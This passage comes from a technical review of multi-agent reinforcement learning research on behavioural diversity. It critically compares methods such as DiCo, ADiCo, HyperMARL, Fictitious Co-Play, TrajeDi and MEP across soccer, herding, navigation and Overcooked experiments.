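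Li, Pan and Zhang tested Kaleidoscope in eleven scenarios, including simulated robot bodies and a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark, and it performed better overall than six other sharing schemes. The added term contributed most to this result. Without it, switching off weights made performance worse, which they attribute to each policy having fewer weights. However, the term rewards differences between networks rather than differences in behaviour.

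In the same tests, simply sharing one network with an index generally beat using separate networks, with the one exception of a simulated robot whose legs were divided among several agents. Li, Pan and Zhang attribute the advantage largely to the shared network learning from more experience.

Tessera and colleagues designed HyperMARL to reduce conflict between agents' updates without using a diversity bonus. A network generates each agent's policy weights from that agent's identity. HyperMARL averages the policy updates from each agent's experience before combining them across agents to train this network. When the researchers also fed observations into the network, mixing identity and observation again, performance fell in a task where four agents must disperse and in one where 17 agents control a simulated human body.

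The generating network receives a list of numbers for each agent, which training can adjust. The lists start equally far apart, with an average cosine distance of 1. The distance fell to 0.88 when four agents had to reach the same goal, and stayed close to 1, at 1.01, when each had its own goal. HyperMARL also matched shared networks on StarCraft-like maps that favour uniform behaviour. Agents can therefore become different when the task requires it, without being rewarded for differing.

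None of the comparisons of HyperMARL, Kaleidoscope and CDS with rival methods equalises total parameters, tuning and computation all at once, so small differences in their scores are weak evidence about diversity. Tessera and colleagues gave each HyperMARL agent a policy network of the same capacity as in the rival methods, and used the rivals' original code and settings. But HyperMARL has more weights in total, because its generating network is large. Once trained, Kaleidoscope needed 10 to 32 per cent fewer calculations than a shared network, but this does not show that its training needed fewer. For CDS, Li and colleagues tuned the bonus but used published settings for the rival methods.

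Sharing a policy network can also make little difference. *CocoRNA* (2026) divides the design of RNA molecules among several agents with different sub-tasks. Over six runs, giving them all the same network lowered performance only slightly.

### Evolved sheepdogs

Evolution can also produce diverse agents. Hallauer (2023), in *The Impact of Behavioural Diversity in the Evolution of Multi-Agent Systems*, evolved simulated sheepdogs to drive sheep into a circular pen in the middle of a field. The sheep flock together, flee from dogs and avoid the pen. The score is the share of sheep captured within 800 time steps.

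The herding task had three levels of difficulty. In the easy version, 20 dogs chased 10 sheep and could run twice as fast as them. In the medium version, 15 dogs chased 15 sheep that were equally fast, and in the difficult version, 10 dogs chased 20 sheep that were twice as fast as the dogs.

Each dog's controller was a small neural network with 110 weights. An ordinary genetic algorithm tested a population of 100 candidates, selected mainly the better ones, and combined and randomly altered their weights to produce the next generation. Hallauer compared this with MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of candidates that behave differently. The archive had 729 cells, defined by a dog's average distance from the nearest other dog, from the nearest sheep and from the pen. A new candidate entered the archive if its cell was empty or held a lower-scoring one. A mediocre candidate that kept an unusual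 distance from the sheep could therefore stay in the archive and serve as a parent.

MAP-Elites preserves variety among candidates, which does not by itself make a team diverse. Hallauer therefore tested three types of team. In a uniform team, all the dogs had the same controller. In a directly evolved mixed team, each candidate contained separate weights for each dog. An assembled team combined controllers already evolved in uniform teams, and further evolution chose which dog received which. The scores are the best in the final generation, averaged over 20 runs of 200 generations.

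| Team | Search method for the controllers | Easy | Medium | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Genetic algorithm | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Uniform | MAP-Elites | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Mixed, evolved directly | Genetic algorithm | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Mixed, evolved directly | MAP-Elites | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Assembled | Genetic algorithm | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Assembled | MAP-Elites | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

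MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of differing behaviours, brought no consistent benefit. For uniform teams, it was significantly better in the difficult task and significantly worse in the medium one. Hallauer suggests that the task was too simple for the archive to help, because the best behaviours all lay in one region of it.

Mixed teams that evolved directly did much worse than uniform ones at every level. In the easy task, evolution had to find 2,200 weights for a mixed team, compared with 110 for a uniform one, and scores under the genetic algorithm were still rising when the runs ended. Training separate networks presents a similar difficulty.

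Assembled teams did best, scoring significantly higher than uniform teams with controllers from the same search method in every case except the difficult task with MAP-Elites. Hallauer concludes that mixed teams can outperform uniform ones. But the assembled teams drew on the best controllers from all 20 earlier runs and then had another 200 generations of search, whereas each uniform team came from a single run.

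Two results suggest that this head start explains much of the advantage. When the controllers came from the genetic algorithm, the best random mixtures in the first generation scored almost as well as the final teams, so choosing the right combination added little. Teams built from MAP-Elites controllers contained more distinct behaviours than teams built from the genetic algorithm's controllers, but scored significantly higher only in the easy task. A stricter test would give uniform teams the same pool of controllers and the same extra search.

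## Soccer, foraging and narrow passages: setting a team's diversity

Diversity Control (DiCo) holds a team's SND at a value the researcher chooses, which a diversity bonus does not do. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) presented it both as a way to train better teams and as a research tool. Researchers can use it to train otherwise identical teams at several levels of diversity and compare their rewards.

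### Rescaling the differences between agents

Under DiCo, each agent's policy has two parts. A network that all the agents share gives a common output for an observation o. Each agent also has its own network, which gives a deviation from the common output. DiCo multiplies the deviations by a single factor before adding them:

policyᵢ(o) = shared(o) + (SND_target / SND_current) × deviationᵢ(o)

SND_current is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. The formula adds the means and standard deviations of the action distributions, not the actions agents draw from them.

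Suppose two robots have one action dimension and equal spread, and the training data contain two observations, A and B. The gap between the robots' mean actions averages 0.4 over the two observations, and the target is 0.2, so the factor is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

| Observation | Shared output | Deviations | Actions before rescaling | Gap | Actions after rescaling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.5 and −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.0 | 0.3 |
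| B | 0.5 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | | 0.4 | | 0.2 |

The shared output cancels when one action is subtracted from the other, so only the deviations affect the gap. Halving every deviation therefore halves every gap and the average gap. Bettini and colleagues prove that the same holds for the Wasserstein distance between normal distributions if the spread comes entirely from the shared network or entirely from the individual networks.

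If both robots doubled their deviations, the factor would halve and their actions would stay the same. They can only move their differences from one observation to another. For example, they could learn to act identically at B and 0.4 apart at A, which still gives an average of 0.2. The team can thus act more differently where that is most useful, while the average stays at the target.

DiCo estimates SND from each batch of training data. Because batches vary, it keeps a running average of these estimates. After training, the scaling factor stays fixed. With a target of 0, the deviations are zero, so the agents all follow one shared policy. Without rescaling, the team is "unconstrained", and its diversity can settle at any level.

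DiCo doesn't reward agents for being different, so it avoids the main drawback of a diversity bonus. But agents could sometimes meet the diversity target without behaving differently. For example, if velocity cannot exceed 1, two robots whose policies output 1 and 5 move at the same speed, even though their outputs are 4 apart. For deterministic policies with limited actions, Bettini and colleagues therefore penalise outputs outside the permitted range.

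### Choosing a target

Agents can forgo a diversity bonus if pursuing it would lose them too much reward, but DiCo enforces its target however much reward they lose. Bettini and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated robots that had to drive to separate goals. With a target of 0, the robots stopped at the midpoint between the goals. With higher targets, they earned more reward and learned to act differently mainly between the goals, where they had to drive in opposite directions. With a target of 1.5, training became unstable because the robots could no longer act alike even where both goals lay in the same direction.

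When both robots had the same goal, a diversity target of 0 worked best. At a target of 1, only one robot reached the goal, and the other had to do something completely different. DiCo can therefore make a team perform worse by enforcing diversity that the task does not need.

A version of the game Tag showed the opposite problem. Two chasers pursued one escapee, which had learned to flee early in training and then stopped learning. Chasers with no constraint on their diversity reached an SND of about 0.3 and earned little more reward than a homogeneous pair. Both pairs took the shortest path to the escapee. Fixing the SND at 0.3 made no difference, but fixing it at 0.6 almost doubled the reward across five training runs. At 0.6, one chaser followed the escapee round an obstacle while the other went the long way to cut it off.

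The unconstrained chasers could have learned the same tactic but did not find it. In Tag, then, DiCo helped by ruling out the obvious strategy and forcing the learning algorithm to search for others.

Low diversity targets can also speed up learning. Four agents inside a large box had to push it to a goal, which mostly requires pushing in the same direction. Teams with targets of 0 and 0.1 learned this faster than unconstrained teams, which became more diverse than the task required. Teams with a target of 1.2 did even worse than the unconstrained teams.

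Bettini and colleagues say DiCo's main limitation is that choosing a target diversity takes some knowledge of the task. Researchers without that knowledge can train teams at several targets and keep the best one, but this multiplies the amount of training.

### A scripted soccer opponent

Bettini and colleagues used DiCo to test their broader claim that diversity is fundamental to collective learning. They chose soccer to study team play, a foraging task to study exploration, and a narrow passage to study recovery from disruption.

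In the soccer matches, the learning team shares one reward. It gains 100 for scoring, loses 100 for conceding, and gains 10 for each unit of distance the ball moves closer to the opponents' goal. A match ends at the first goal or after 500 steps, which represent 50 seconds. In the non-kicking version, players can only push the ball by running into it. In the kicking version, they can also turn and shoot.

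The opponents follow a program that Bettini and colleagues wrote by hand. An opponent with the ball dribbles towards the goal. The others consider random positions on the pitch and move to those that the program rates highly, such as positions that are close to the ball, protect their own goal or keep them apart from teammates.

Three settings between 0 and 1 control the opponents' strength. One sets their speed, and at 0 they stand still. The other two set how well they judge situations and how precisely they carry out their plans. The learning team first practises without opponents. The opponents then join, and all three settings rise together as training continues. All teams in a comparison face the same schedule.

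The researchers report results on a scale from −1 (the opponents score in every match) to 1 (the learning team scores in every match). An average of 0.75 could mean that the team wins three matches in four and draws the rest, or that it wins seven in eight and loses the rest.

### Two against two

All the teams learned to score on an empty pitch. Once opponents joined, homogeneous teams did worse than diverse ones. Among teams that could not kick, a target SND of 0.2 gave better results than 0.1 or 0.5. Among teams that could kick, the best target was 0.75, and teams trained at that level recovered fastest after strong opponents arrived. The 0.2 and 0.75 targets are not directly comparable because kicking extends the range of possible actions.

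Unconstrained teams became very diverse. They did better than homogeneous teams but worse than the best teams with controlled diversity. Bettini and colleagues argue that some skills, such as dribbling, are useful to every player, and that a moderate diversity target lets players share these skills while still choosing different positions and tactics.

Homogeneous players tended to chase the ball together. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to the reward for moving the ball forward, which draws every player to the same place. A pack can push the ball past a defender, but when it loses the ball, nobody is left to defend.

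Players on diverse teams passed to each other. In one match, a player ran straight to the opponents' goal while a teammate took the ball past an opponent in the corner and sent it across. In another, one player blocked an opponent while a teammate took the ball, a tactic that works because the simulation doesn't penalise collisions. These matches were selected, so they show what the teams could do more than how often they did it.

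### Five against five

In five-a-side games, the policies had more shared parts. Shared networks first processed information about the opponents and let teammates exchange messages. Individual deviations were added only at the last stage, so even the diverse teams shared most of their processing.

In the non-kicking version, controlled teams averaged about 1 and homogeneous teams 0.75. The kicking version was harder because the pitch was more crowded, and controlled teams again did best. Unconstrained kicking teams failed to learn the game. They became extremely diverse and learned slowly, which Bettini and colleagues attribute to the players not sharing skills they all needed.

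The soccer results support holding a team's diversity at a moderate level. They are hard to read as evidence that more diversity is better, because the unconstrained teams failed despite being more diverse than the successful ones.

In some of the controlled teams, one player became a goalkeeper, staying in its own goal area and intercepting attacks. To check that this was a lasting role, the researchers gave the goalkeeper's policy its teammates' observations, and it still tended to move towards its own goal. The distances between policies showed the same thing, since one player's policy was far from all the others.

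According to Bettini and colleagues, a homogeneous team cannot develop this role because its players must act alike in the same situation. This does rule out having one particular player always keep goal. But a shared policy could still include a rule such as "defend the goal if you are the player nearest to it", and the players could observe enough to follow it. The homogeneous teams failed to learn such a defence, but the experiment does not show that they were incapable of it.

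### The missing index and the choice of target

The soccer players' listed observations include positions and velocities but no agent index. A shared network with an index could keep one player permanently in goal, so it would have been a stronger baseline. Fu and colleagues had found that such a network scored well in most of their football scenarios without any diversity bonus. The soccer experiments therefore compare controlled diversity with the weakest common form of parameter sharing, and part of the performance gap may come from the missing index.

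Each soccer result also rests on only three training runs. Every data point covers 480 matches per run, enough to measure each trained team precisely, but three runs give little information about how much the outcome varies between runs. One unlucky run could noticeably shrink or widen a gap of 0.25 in the five-player game.

The controlled teams had a further advantage because the researchers tried several diversity targets for them but only one setting for the homogeneous team. Chance affects the average reward at each target, so the best of several averages is likely to be somewhat too high. A stricter test would choose the target in one set of runs and measure its reward in another.

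These doubts about the baseline apply less to the comparison between diversity targets, since all the controlled teams have individual networks. The comparison also agrees with the experiments on Tag and on driving to separate goals, where the level of diversity affected the reward. The evidence that a well-chosen target helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that homogeneous teams cannot play soccer.

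### Ten thousand matches between the best teams

Bettini and colleagues then had the best diverse five-player team, trained with a target of 0.2, play the best homogeneous one. Both teams scored in almost every match against the scripted opponent, and they had not played each other in training.

The diverse team won 50.6 per cent of 10,000 matches and drew or lost the rest. Its lead over the homogeneous team was therefore at least 1.2 percentage points, and the more draws there were, the larger the lead. The diverse team had the ball more often and spent more time in its opponents' half. Across 1,000 of the matches, the ball was mostly in the homogeneous team's half, and the diverse team's attacks were spread more widely across the pitch.

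Over 10,000 matches, chance accounts for only about half a percentage point of uncertainty in the win rate. But the same two sets of policies played every match, so the result shows only which of these two teams was better. Teams from other training runs might have produced a different result. Playing matches between many pairs of teams would test the training methods better than adding matches between the same pair.

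The homogeneous team's near-perfect record against the script may have come from the three runs that averaged 0.75. If so, the other two runs averaged only about 0.63. One shared policy would then have learned to beat the script almost every time, and much of the average gap would reflect how reliably each method finds a good policy.

The researchers suggest that the diverse team coped better with an unfamiliar opponent because its players had produced more varied situations during training. This is plausible, but the contest does not test it. The diverse team may simply have learned better tactics, such as keeping a player back to defend.

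### Players with different bodies

In another version of the five-player game, the goalkeeper was big and slow, the attackers were small and fast, and the defenders were in between. Teams with higher diversity targets coped better as the opponents grew stronger. Players with the same body behaved similarly, and the goalkeeper behaved least like the attackers, whose bodies differed most from its own.

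During training, the players always started in roughly the same formation, with one at the back and two rows of two in front. Bettini and colleagues then lined them up in random order. Players in the diverse team kept their roles wherever they started, while those in the homogeneous team all used the same strategy regardless of their bodies.

The homogeneous players had been using their starting positions to work out their roles, so their division of labour broke down when those positions changed. Something similar happened to the two robots in the corridor when their velocity readings became noisy.

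The homogeneous players did not observe their own size or top speed, so after the change of formation they had little to distinguish a goalkeeper from an attacker. In the diverse team, each network always controlled the same body. Giving the shared network each player's index or size would have provided similar information. The experiment shows that agents need some lasting link between body and behaviour, and separate networks are one way to provide it.

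### Pac-Men: exploring four corridors

Unlike the soccer experiments, the Pac-Men task includes a comparison with an agent index. Four agents start in the middle of a crossroads. The left and right corridors are twice as long as the downward one, and the upward corridor is three times as long as the downward one. Each corridor ends in food, and the team earns a reward of 1 the first time an agent eats it.

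An agent sees only whether there is food in the three-by-three block of cells around it, and it does not know its own position. Until they find food, all the agents get the same empty observation everywhere, so each agent's policy can do little more than choose a direction and stick to it. To find all the food, the team needs four agents that each move in a different direction.

For this task, Bettini and colleagues set a minimum SND instead of an exact value. DiCo then rescales the deviations only when the team's diversity falls below the minimum. They compared several minimums with two homogeneous teams, one with an index and one without, over six runs.

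Without an index, the agents all went to the same food. Adding an index let them take different corridors, but the team still learned more slowly and earned less reward than teams with a high minimum diversity. Teams with a minimum of 2 or more learned much faster from the start. Only teams with high diversity explored the whole map and found the food at the end of the longest corridor.

This is stronger evidence for DiCo than the soccer results, because the index let the shared network tell agents apart and there were six runs instead of three. It also fits the finding by Tessera and colleagues that a shared network with an index often fails to learn a division of labour it could represent.

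The diverse teams are probably faster because DiCo enforces the minimum diversity from the first batch of training, so agents head in different directions before they have received any reward. Agents that share a network with an index have to learn from experience to separate.

The task suits this kind of exploration unusually well. Different actions take agents to different places, and each corridor needs only one agent. Amir and colleagues predict a gain from specialists when the reward has the shape this creates. If two agents had to walk down the same corridor to open a door together, a high minimum diversity could delay the discovery. The results therefore support using diversity to spread agents out, which is only one form of exploration.

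Two experiments in the original DiCo study support the same conclusion. In the first, four agents started together and had to collect four pieces of food. Each agent could observe the positions of all four pieces. Homogeneous agents moved as a group and collected the food one piece at a time. Unconstrained agents split up, but two of them sometimes went for the same piece. With a target SND of 6, each agent went to a different piece, and training was shorter.

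In the second, three agents had to visit as many different cells of a map as possible. Unconstrained agents spread out at first but later returned to cells others had already visited, whereas agents with a diversity target of 5 covered separate areas. The first result is based on four training runs and the second on three.

### Dynamic Passage: recovering from a disruption

In Dynamic Passage, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, must pass through two gaps in a wall and reach a goal. In a similar earlier experiment, with one large and one small gap, a shared network never succeeded. Here, one gap changes width during training. Each training iteration used 60,000 time steps, and the results cover six runs. The heterogeneous team's diversity was unconstrained, so this experiment compares separate policies with a shared one and does not test DiCo's diversity target.

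| Iterations | Gaps | Heterogeneous team | Homogeneous team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both wide | Learns the task, with low diversity | Learns the task |
| 100–700 | One too narrow for the larger robot | Drops to a reward of 0.5, then recovers as its diversity rises | Drops to 0.5 and does not learn which robot should take which gap |
| 700–900 | Both wide | Regains its earlier reward, and its diversity stays high | Regains its earlier reward |
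| From 900 | One narrow again | No loss | The same loss as before |

The robots and the gaps both start in random order, so a team that ignores size sends the larger robot to the wide gap about half the time, which explains the reward of 0.5. The heterogeneous team learned to send the larger robot to the wide gap every time. It kept doing so after iteration 700, when this was no longer necessary, so it was ready when the gap narrowed again.

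When the gap first narrowed, the heterogeneous team lost as much as the homogeneous one, so diversity did not protect it against a new problem. Its advantage was that it could learn a solution and keep it for the 200 iterations until the problem returned. Bettini and colleagues call this a latent skill and conclude that diversity makes teams resilient, which is a broader claim than the result supports.

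The team also had no incentive to drop the solution, because when both gaps are wide, sending the larger robot to one particular gap works as well as any other choice. A skill that slowed the team down in normal conditions might have disappeared before the next disruption.

The homogeneous team probably failed for the same reason as in the earlier experiment. The robots do not observe their own sizes or the widths of the gaps, and the shared policy apparently had no index to identify the larger robot. Adding an index would have tested whether a shared network could learn and retain the solution.

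Pac-Men and Dynamic Passage both require agents with the same information to do different things, and soccer with different bodies comes close to requiring this. Because the researchers chose tasks in which different roles would be useful, these tasks show how much diversity can help when a team needs it, but not how often teams need it.

### Tuning the target during training

A method that can raise or lower the target by itself offers a better test of whether diversity is generally useful. Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one called Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo). It varies DiCo's target slightly during training and moves it in whichever direction increases the reward. Each cycle has five steps:

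1. Add a small wave to the current target, so that the SND used in this cycle is target + a × sin(φ), where a is the height of the wave and φ is the current point on it.
2. Train the team with DiCo at that SND for 60,000 time steps.
3. Stop learning and measure the average reward over 200 episodes.
4. Filter out slow changes in the reward, such as the general improvement from training, and multiply what remains by sin(φ).
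5. Smooth the result over several cycles, move the target in proportion to it, and advance to the next point on the wave.

Suppose the target is 0.5 and the wave moves it between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6, where sin(φ) is 1, the reward is 0.05 above its trend. At 0.4, where sin(φ) is −1, the reward is 0.05 below its trend. Multiplying each deviation by sin(φ) gives +0.05 in both cases, so ADiCo raises the target. If more diversity had lowered the reward, both products would have been negative and ADiCo would have lowered the target.

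Patel and Jerath tested ADiCo on teams of three agents in two tasks. They ran each version of each task five times, for 12 million time steps per run. In Navigation, the agents drive to one, two or three goals. In Balance, they jointly carry a platform with a ball of mass 2, 3 or 4 on it.

| Task | SND reached by ADiCo | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, three goals | About 1.2 to 1.3 | Similar to the best fixed target |
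| Navigation, two goals | About 0.8 | Similar to the best fixed target |
| Navigation, one goal | Near 0 | Similar to the best fixed target |
| Balance, all three masses | Low | Similar to a fixed target of 0 |

The value for two goals is as expected from the value for three. When two of the three agents share a goal, only two of the three pairs of agents need to differ. If those pairs are as far apart as in the task with three goals, the average over all three pairs is two thirds of 1.2 to 1.3, or about 0.8 to 0.87.

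In Balance, the reward of unconstrained teams declined as their diversity increased, and with the heaviest ball their performance collapsed. The agents presumably have to coordinate their forces so closely that individual deviations destabilise the platform. Behaving differently prevented the agents from doing a task that they could do with similar policies.

These results count against the strong claim that diversity is a fundamental component of collective learning. In four of the six versions, a method that could set diversity at any level kept it low. The results support the weaker claim that a training method should be able to produce diversity when the task requires it. The count of four in six has no wider significance, though, because it depends on which versions the researchers chose.

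ADiCo also needs less training to find a target. Patel and Jerath trained DiCo teams at nine fixed targets from 0 to 2, which took 108 million time steps per run of the whole search, compared with 12 million for ADiCo. In Navigation with three goals, ADiCo reached the same range whether its target started at 0, 0.5 or 1. But it has other settings, including the size and speed of the wave and the rate at which the target moves, and Patel and Jerath did not test different values of these.

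In Navigation with three goals, ADiCo teams finished in about 45 to 50 steps, faster than teams with the best fixed target, 1.0. A fixed target of 1.3, close to where ADiCo's target ended, did less well than 1.0. ADiCo's advantage may therefore come from changing the target during training, for instance by letting agents learn shared skills before they separate. Episodes in this task were longer when the adjustment was stopped once the target had settled. Stopping it removes both the wave and the continued movement of the target, so their effects cannot be separated in this comparison.

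ADiCo has not been shown to find a good diversity target in soccer. Patel and Jerath warn that rewards can change for reasons unrelated to diversity, such as opponents adapting. The scripted soccer opponents grow stronger during training, which would lower the reward even if the target were perfect. The method can also settle on a target that is better than nearby values but worse than a more distant one. It sets only one value for the whole team, even if a goalkeeper should differ more from the attackers than the attackers do from each other.

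### Roles that change hands

DiCo and ADiCo attach each deviation to a particular agent. If a goalkeeper drops out during a match, the team also loses the network that produced its behaviour, and no teammate has a deviation trained for that role. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) separates behaviours from agents so that a role can pass from one agent to another.

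They keep DiCo's shared policy and rescaled deviations, but generate the deviations with another network, which runs at the start of an episode and again whenever an event occurs, such as a door opening or a teammate disappearing. The network takes the event and the agents' current observations as input, so an agent that was attacking can receive a defender's deviation. The deviations stay the same between events, which saves computation and keeps the agents from switching roles at every step.

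This also calls for a different measure of diversity. SND compares teammates, so it can be 0 even if a team's behaviour changes during an episode, for instance when all the agents search and then all return to base. Büchi and colleagues instead collect the behaviours from many parallel simulations and average the Wasserstein distances between them, regardless of which agent uses which.

Their method was the only one they tested that solved tasks in which agents had to take over different roles in sequence. Like DiCo, it needs a diversity target set in advance. It also needs a way to detect the relevant events, which is easier for an opening door than for a gradual change, such as a goalkeeper becoming tired.

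## Overcooked: training an agent with diverse partners

The soccer players and robots in the DiCo experiments worked with the teammates they had trained with, so they could rely on roles that had developed in training. An agent that must cooperate with strangers, including people, can't rely on such roles. Researchers try to prepare it by varying its training partners. They call success with a partner never met in training *zero-shot coordination*, and many of them test it in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked.

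### Two cooks and five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues designed this version of Overcooked to make coordination difficult (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks share a grid-based kitchen. They put three onions into a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with whatever it is facing.

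| Kitchen | Layout | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | The cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving | Each cook should do the job that suits its room |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow path round a central counter | The cooks block each other unless they circle in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Two rooms, with onions and dishes in one and pots and serving counter in the other | Neither cook can make and serve soup alone |
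| Counter Circuit | A longer path round a counter | Passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them round |

### Which way round the counter?

The Coordination Ring layout shows why an agent trained only with copies of itself, a method called self-play, can fail with a stranger. Suppose each cook chooses a direction at the start of the game, and the pair earns 1 if the directions match and 0 if they don't. In self-play, both cooks follow the same policy and go clockwise with probability p, so their directions match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as p moves towards 0 or 1. A training run that happens to reach p = 0.51 will therefore tend towards always going clockwise, and one that reaches 0.49 towards always going anticlockwise.

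Cooks from both runs earn the full reward with their own copies, but a cook from one run and a cook from the other block each other every time. Each run has settled on a convention, an arbitrary solution that works only if both partners use it. Self-play gives a cook no reason to check where its partner is heading. Training with equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise partners would give it one, because committing to one direction would earn only 0.5 on average.

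Self-play has produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a mistake by either player hurts both. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects its partner to help it earn 8 points, but the partner makes the wrong move and they earn 1.

To test agents with human-like partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained one network to imitate half of this play and a second to imitate the other half. Self-play agents scored very well with themselves, but they struggled to score as well with the second imitator as the first imitator did. Agents trained with the first imitator did better. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

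Training a group of agents together did not solve the problem either. Agents that share a reward and train together have an incentive to adopt the same convention, which leaves the group with little variety.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, kept the partners apart. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has four steps:

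1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each with different random starting weights and none with any of the others.
2. Save copies, or checkpoints, of each agent during training. Keep the untrained agent, the finished agent and the copy that earns closest to half the finished agent's reward.
3. Freeze all 96 copies, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn at random from the 96.

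Independent runs can produce agents with different conventions, and earlier checkpoints serve as less skilled partners without extra training. Because the partners are frozen, the cooperator has to adapt to them. Its network has memory, so it can use what its partner did earlier in the game.

The researchers tested the FCP cooperator with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: an imitator of human play, self-play agents from new runs, and untrained agents. It made more deliveries than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human imitator. The table compares FCP with versions that leave out the earlier checkpoints or add partners with different network designs. It gives the average number of deliveries in 540 time steps, across the five kitchens and five training runs.

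| Stranger | FCP | Finished partners only | FCP plus varied networks | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitator | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the earlier checkpoints more than halved deliveries with the human imitator. Varying the networks recovered part of this loss but did not increase deliveries when the checkpoints were included.

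The version without earlier checkpoints also had fewer partners, 32 instead of 96, but this does not explain its poor results, because FCP made 8.4 deliveries with the human imitator after training with only 12 partners from four self-play runs. It made 9.1 with eight runs, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, and the number stayed about the same with 64 and 128.

These results suggest that differences in partners' skill mattered more than differences among expert partners. Untrained partners contribute almost nothing, so training with them teaches the cooperator to work around someone in the way and, in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, to make soup alone. FCP made 8.6 deliveries with untrained strangers, so its advantage may come partly from self-reliance as well as from recognising conventions.

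In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. FCP made significantly more deliveries with them than any of the three rival methods, and it again did much worse when trained without the earlier checkpoints. People also preferred FCP as a partner, although its lead over the agent trained with a human imitator was only just significant (p = 0.047). Very little human data went into that rival, because Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of the data to train the imitator. The result shows that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but not that human data are of little use.

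The players' movements support both explanations of FCP's success. People stood still for much of the game, as FCP's untrained partners do, and FCP moved more than the other agents in every kitchen but one. In kitchens with two pots, FCP used the pot it used more only 55.5 per cent of the time, much as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

### Rewarding partners for being different

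FCP relies on chance to produce different conventions, so independent runs can duplicate each other. Teiletche and colleagues trained pairs of agents with a reward for meeting at any of four landmarks. Groups of four self-play runs covered 2.8 landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 expected if each run chose at random. In one group, all four runs chose the same landmark. More runs make it less likely that a convention is missed, but they require more training. Later methods instead reward partners for differing from each other.

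Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), by Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trains n partners and a cooperator B together to maximise

Σᵢ [ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) + J(B, πᵢ) ] + J(B, B) + α × D(π₁, …, πₙ).

J(x, y) is the expected reward when x and y play together, and α weights the diversity bonus D. The bonus is a form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that compares sequences of actions. A setting between 0 and 1 determines whether it compares single actions or whole games. Comparing only whole games would let partners earn the bonus with one unimportant difference in a long sequence.

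The partners also gain from playing well with B, so TrajeDi favours differences that a single cooperator can handle. Lupu and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-by-ten table in which one player picks a row and the other a column. Ten cells pay the full reward of 1. Two of these are in the first column, so a player who picks that column succeeds with a partner who picks either of their rows. Each of the other eight is the only paying cell in its row and column. One cooperator can therefore earn the full reward with two partners who use different solutions only if those solutions are the two cells in the first column.

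The researchers trained 50 cooperators in this way, each with two partners. The cooperators earned as much with each other as with their own copies. Without the bonus, they did only slightly better than chance. In this game, diversity helps the cooperator find a convention that works with more unfamiliar partners, so it doesn't need to identify its partner. Coordination Ring has no such convention, because neither direction works with both kinds of partner.

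The larger test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) report in *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* that when cooperators from separate training runs played together, they averaged 24.09 if trained with TrajeDi and 23.66 if trained without it. Agents trained without a partner population averaged 23.65, so having several partners made almost no difference without the bonus for diversity.

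*Maximum entropy population-based training* (MEP) replaces comparisons of trajectories with a simpler bonus. At each step, a partner receives −α log π̄(a | s) on top of the task reward, where π̄(a | s) is the population's average probability of taking action a in state s. An action with an average probability of 0.05 earns a bonus of 3.0α, and one with a probability of 0.5 earns 0.7α.

Population entropy rises when partners act randomly as well as when they disagree, so the bonus can also produce erratic partners. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* describes a partner that throws onions in random places. In Counter Circuit, raising α from 0 to 0.05 increased the population's entropy from 0.99 to 1.79. The maximum for six actions is ln 6, or about 1.79, so the average policy had become almost completely random, which would be strange for partners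 with different but sensible strategies.

MEP also pairs the cooperator with harder partners more often, because a cooperator that simply maximises its average reward can do well with easy partners and neglect difficult ones. MEP ranks the partners from easiest to hardest and uses the ranks to set the probability of choosing each one. With three partners and a typical setting, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

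With a human imitator, MEP outscored FCP and TrajeDi in all five kitchens, and removing either the bonus or the ranking lowered its scores. With real people, it had the best average across the kitchens. Its cooperator delivered soup in either direction round Coordination Ring, depending on where its partner stood, whereas self-play agents always went the same way. MEP used five partners and FCP used ten, and both methods also used the partners' earlier checkpoints. This shows that MEP needs fewer partners, but FCP kept improving with up to 32 partners in its original tests, so the results don't show that MEP beats FCP at its best.

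### Partners that cooperate badly with each other

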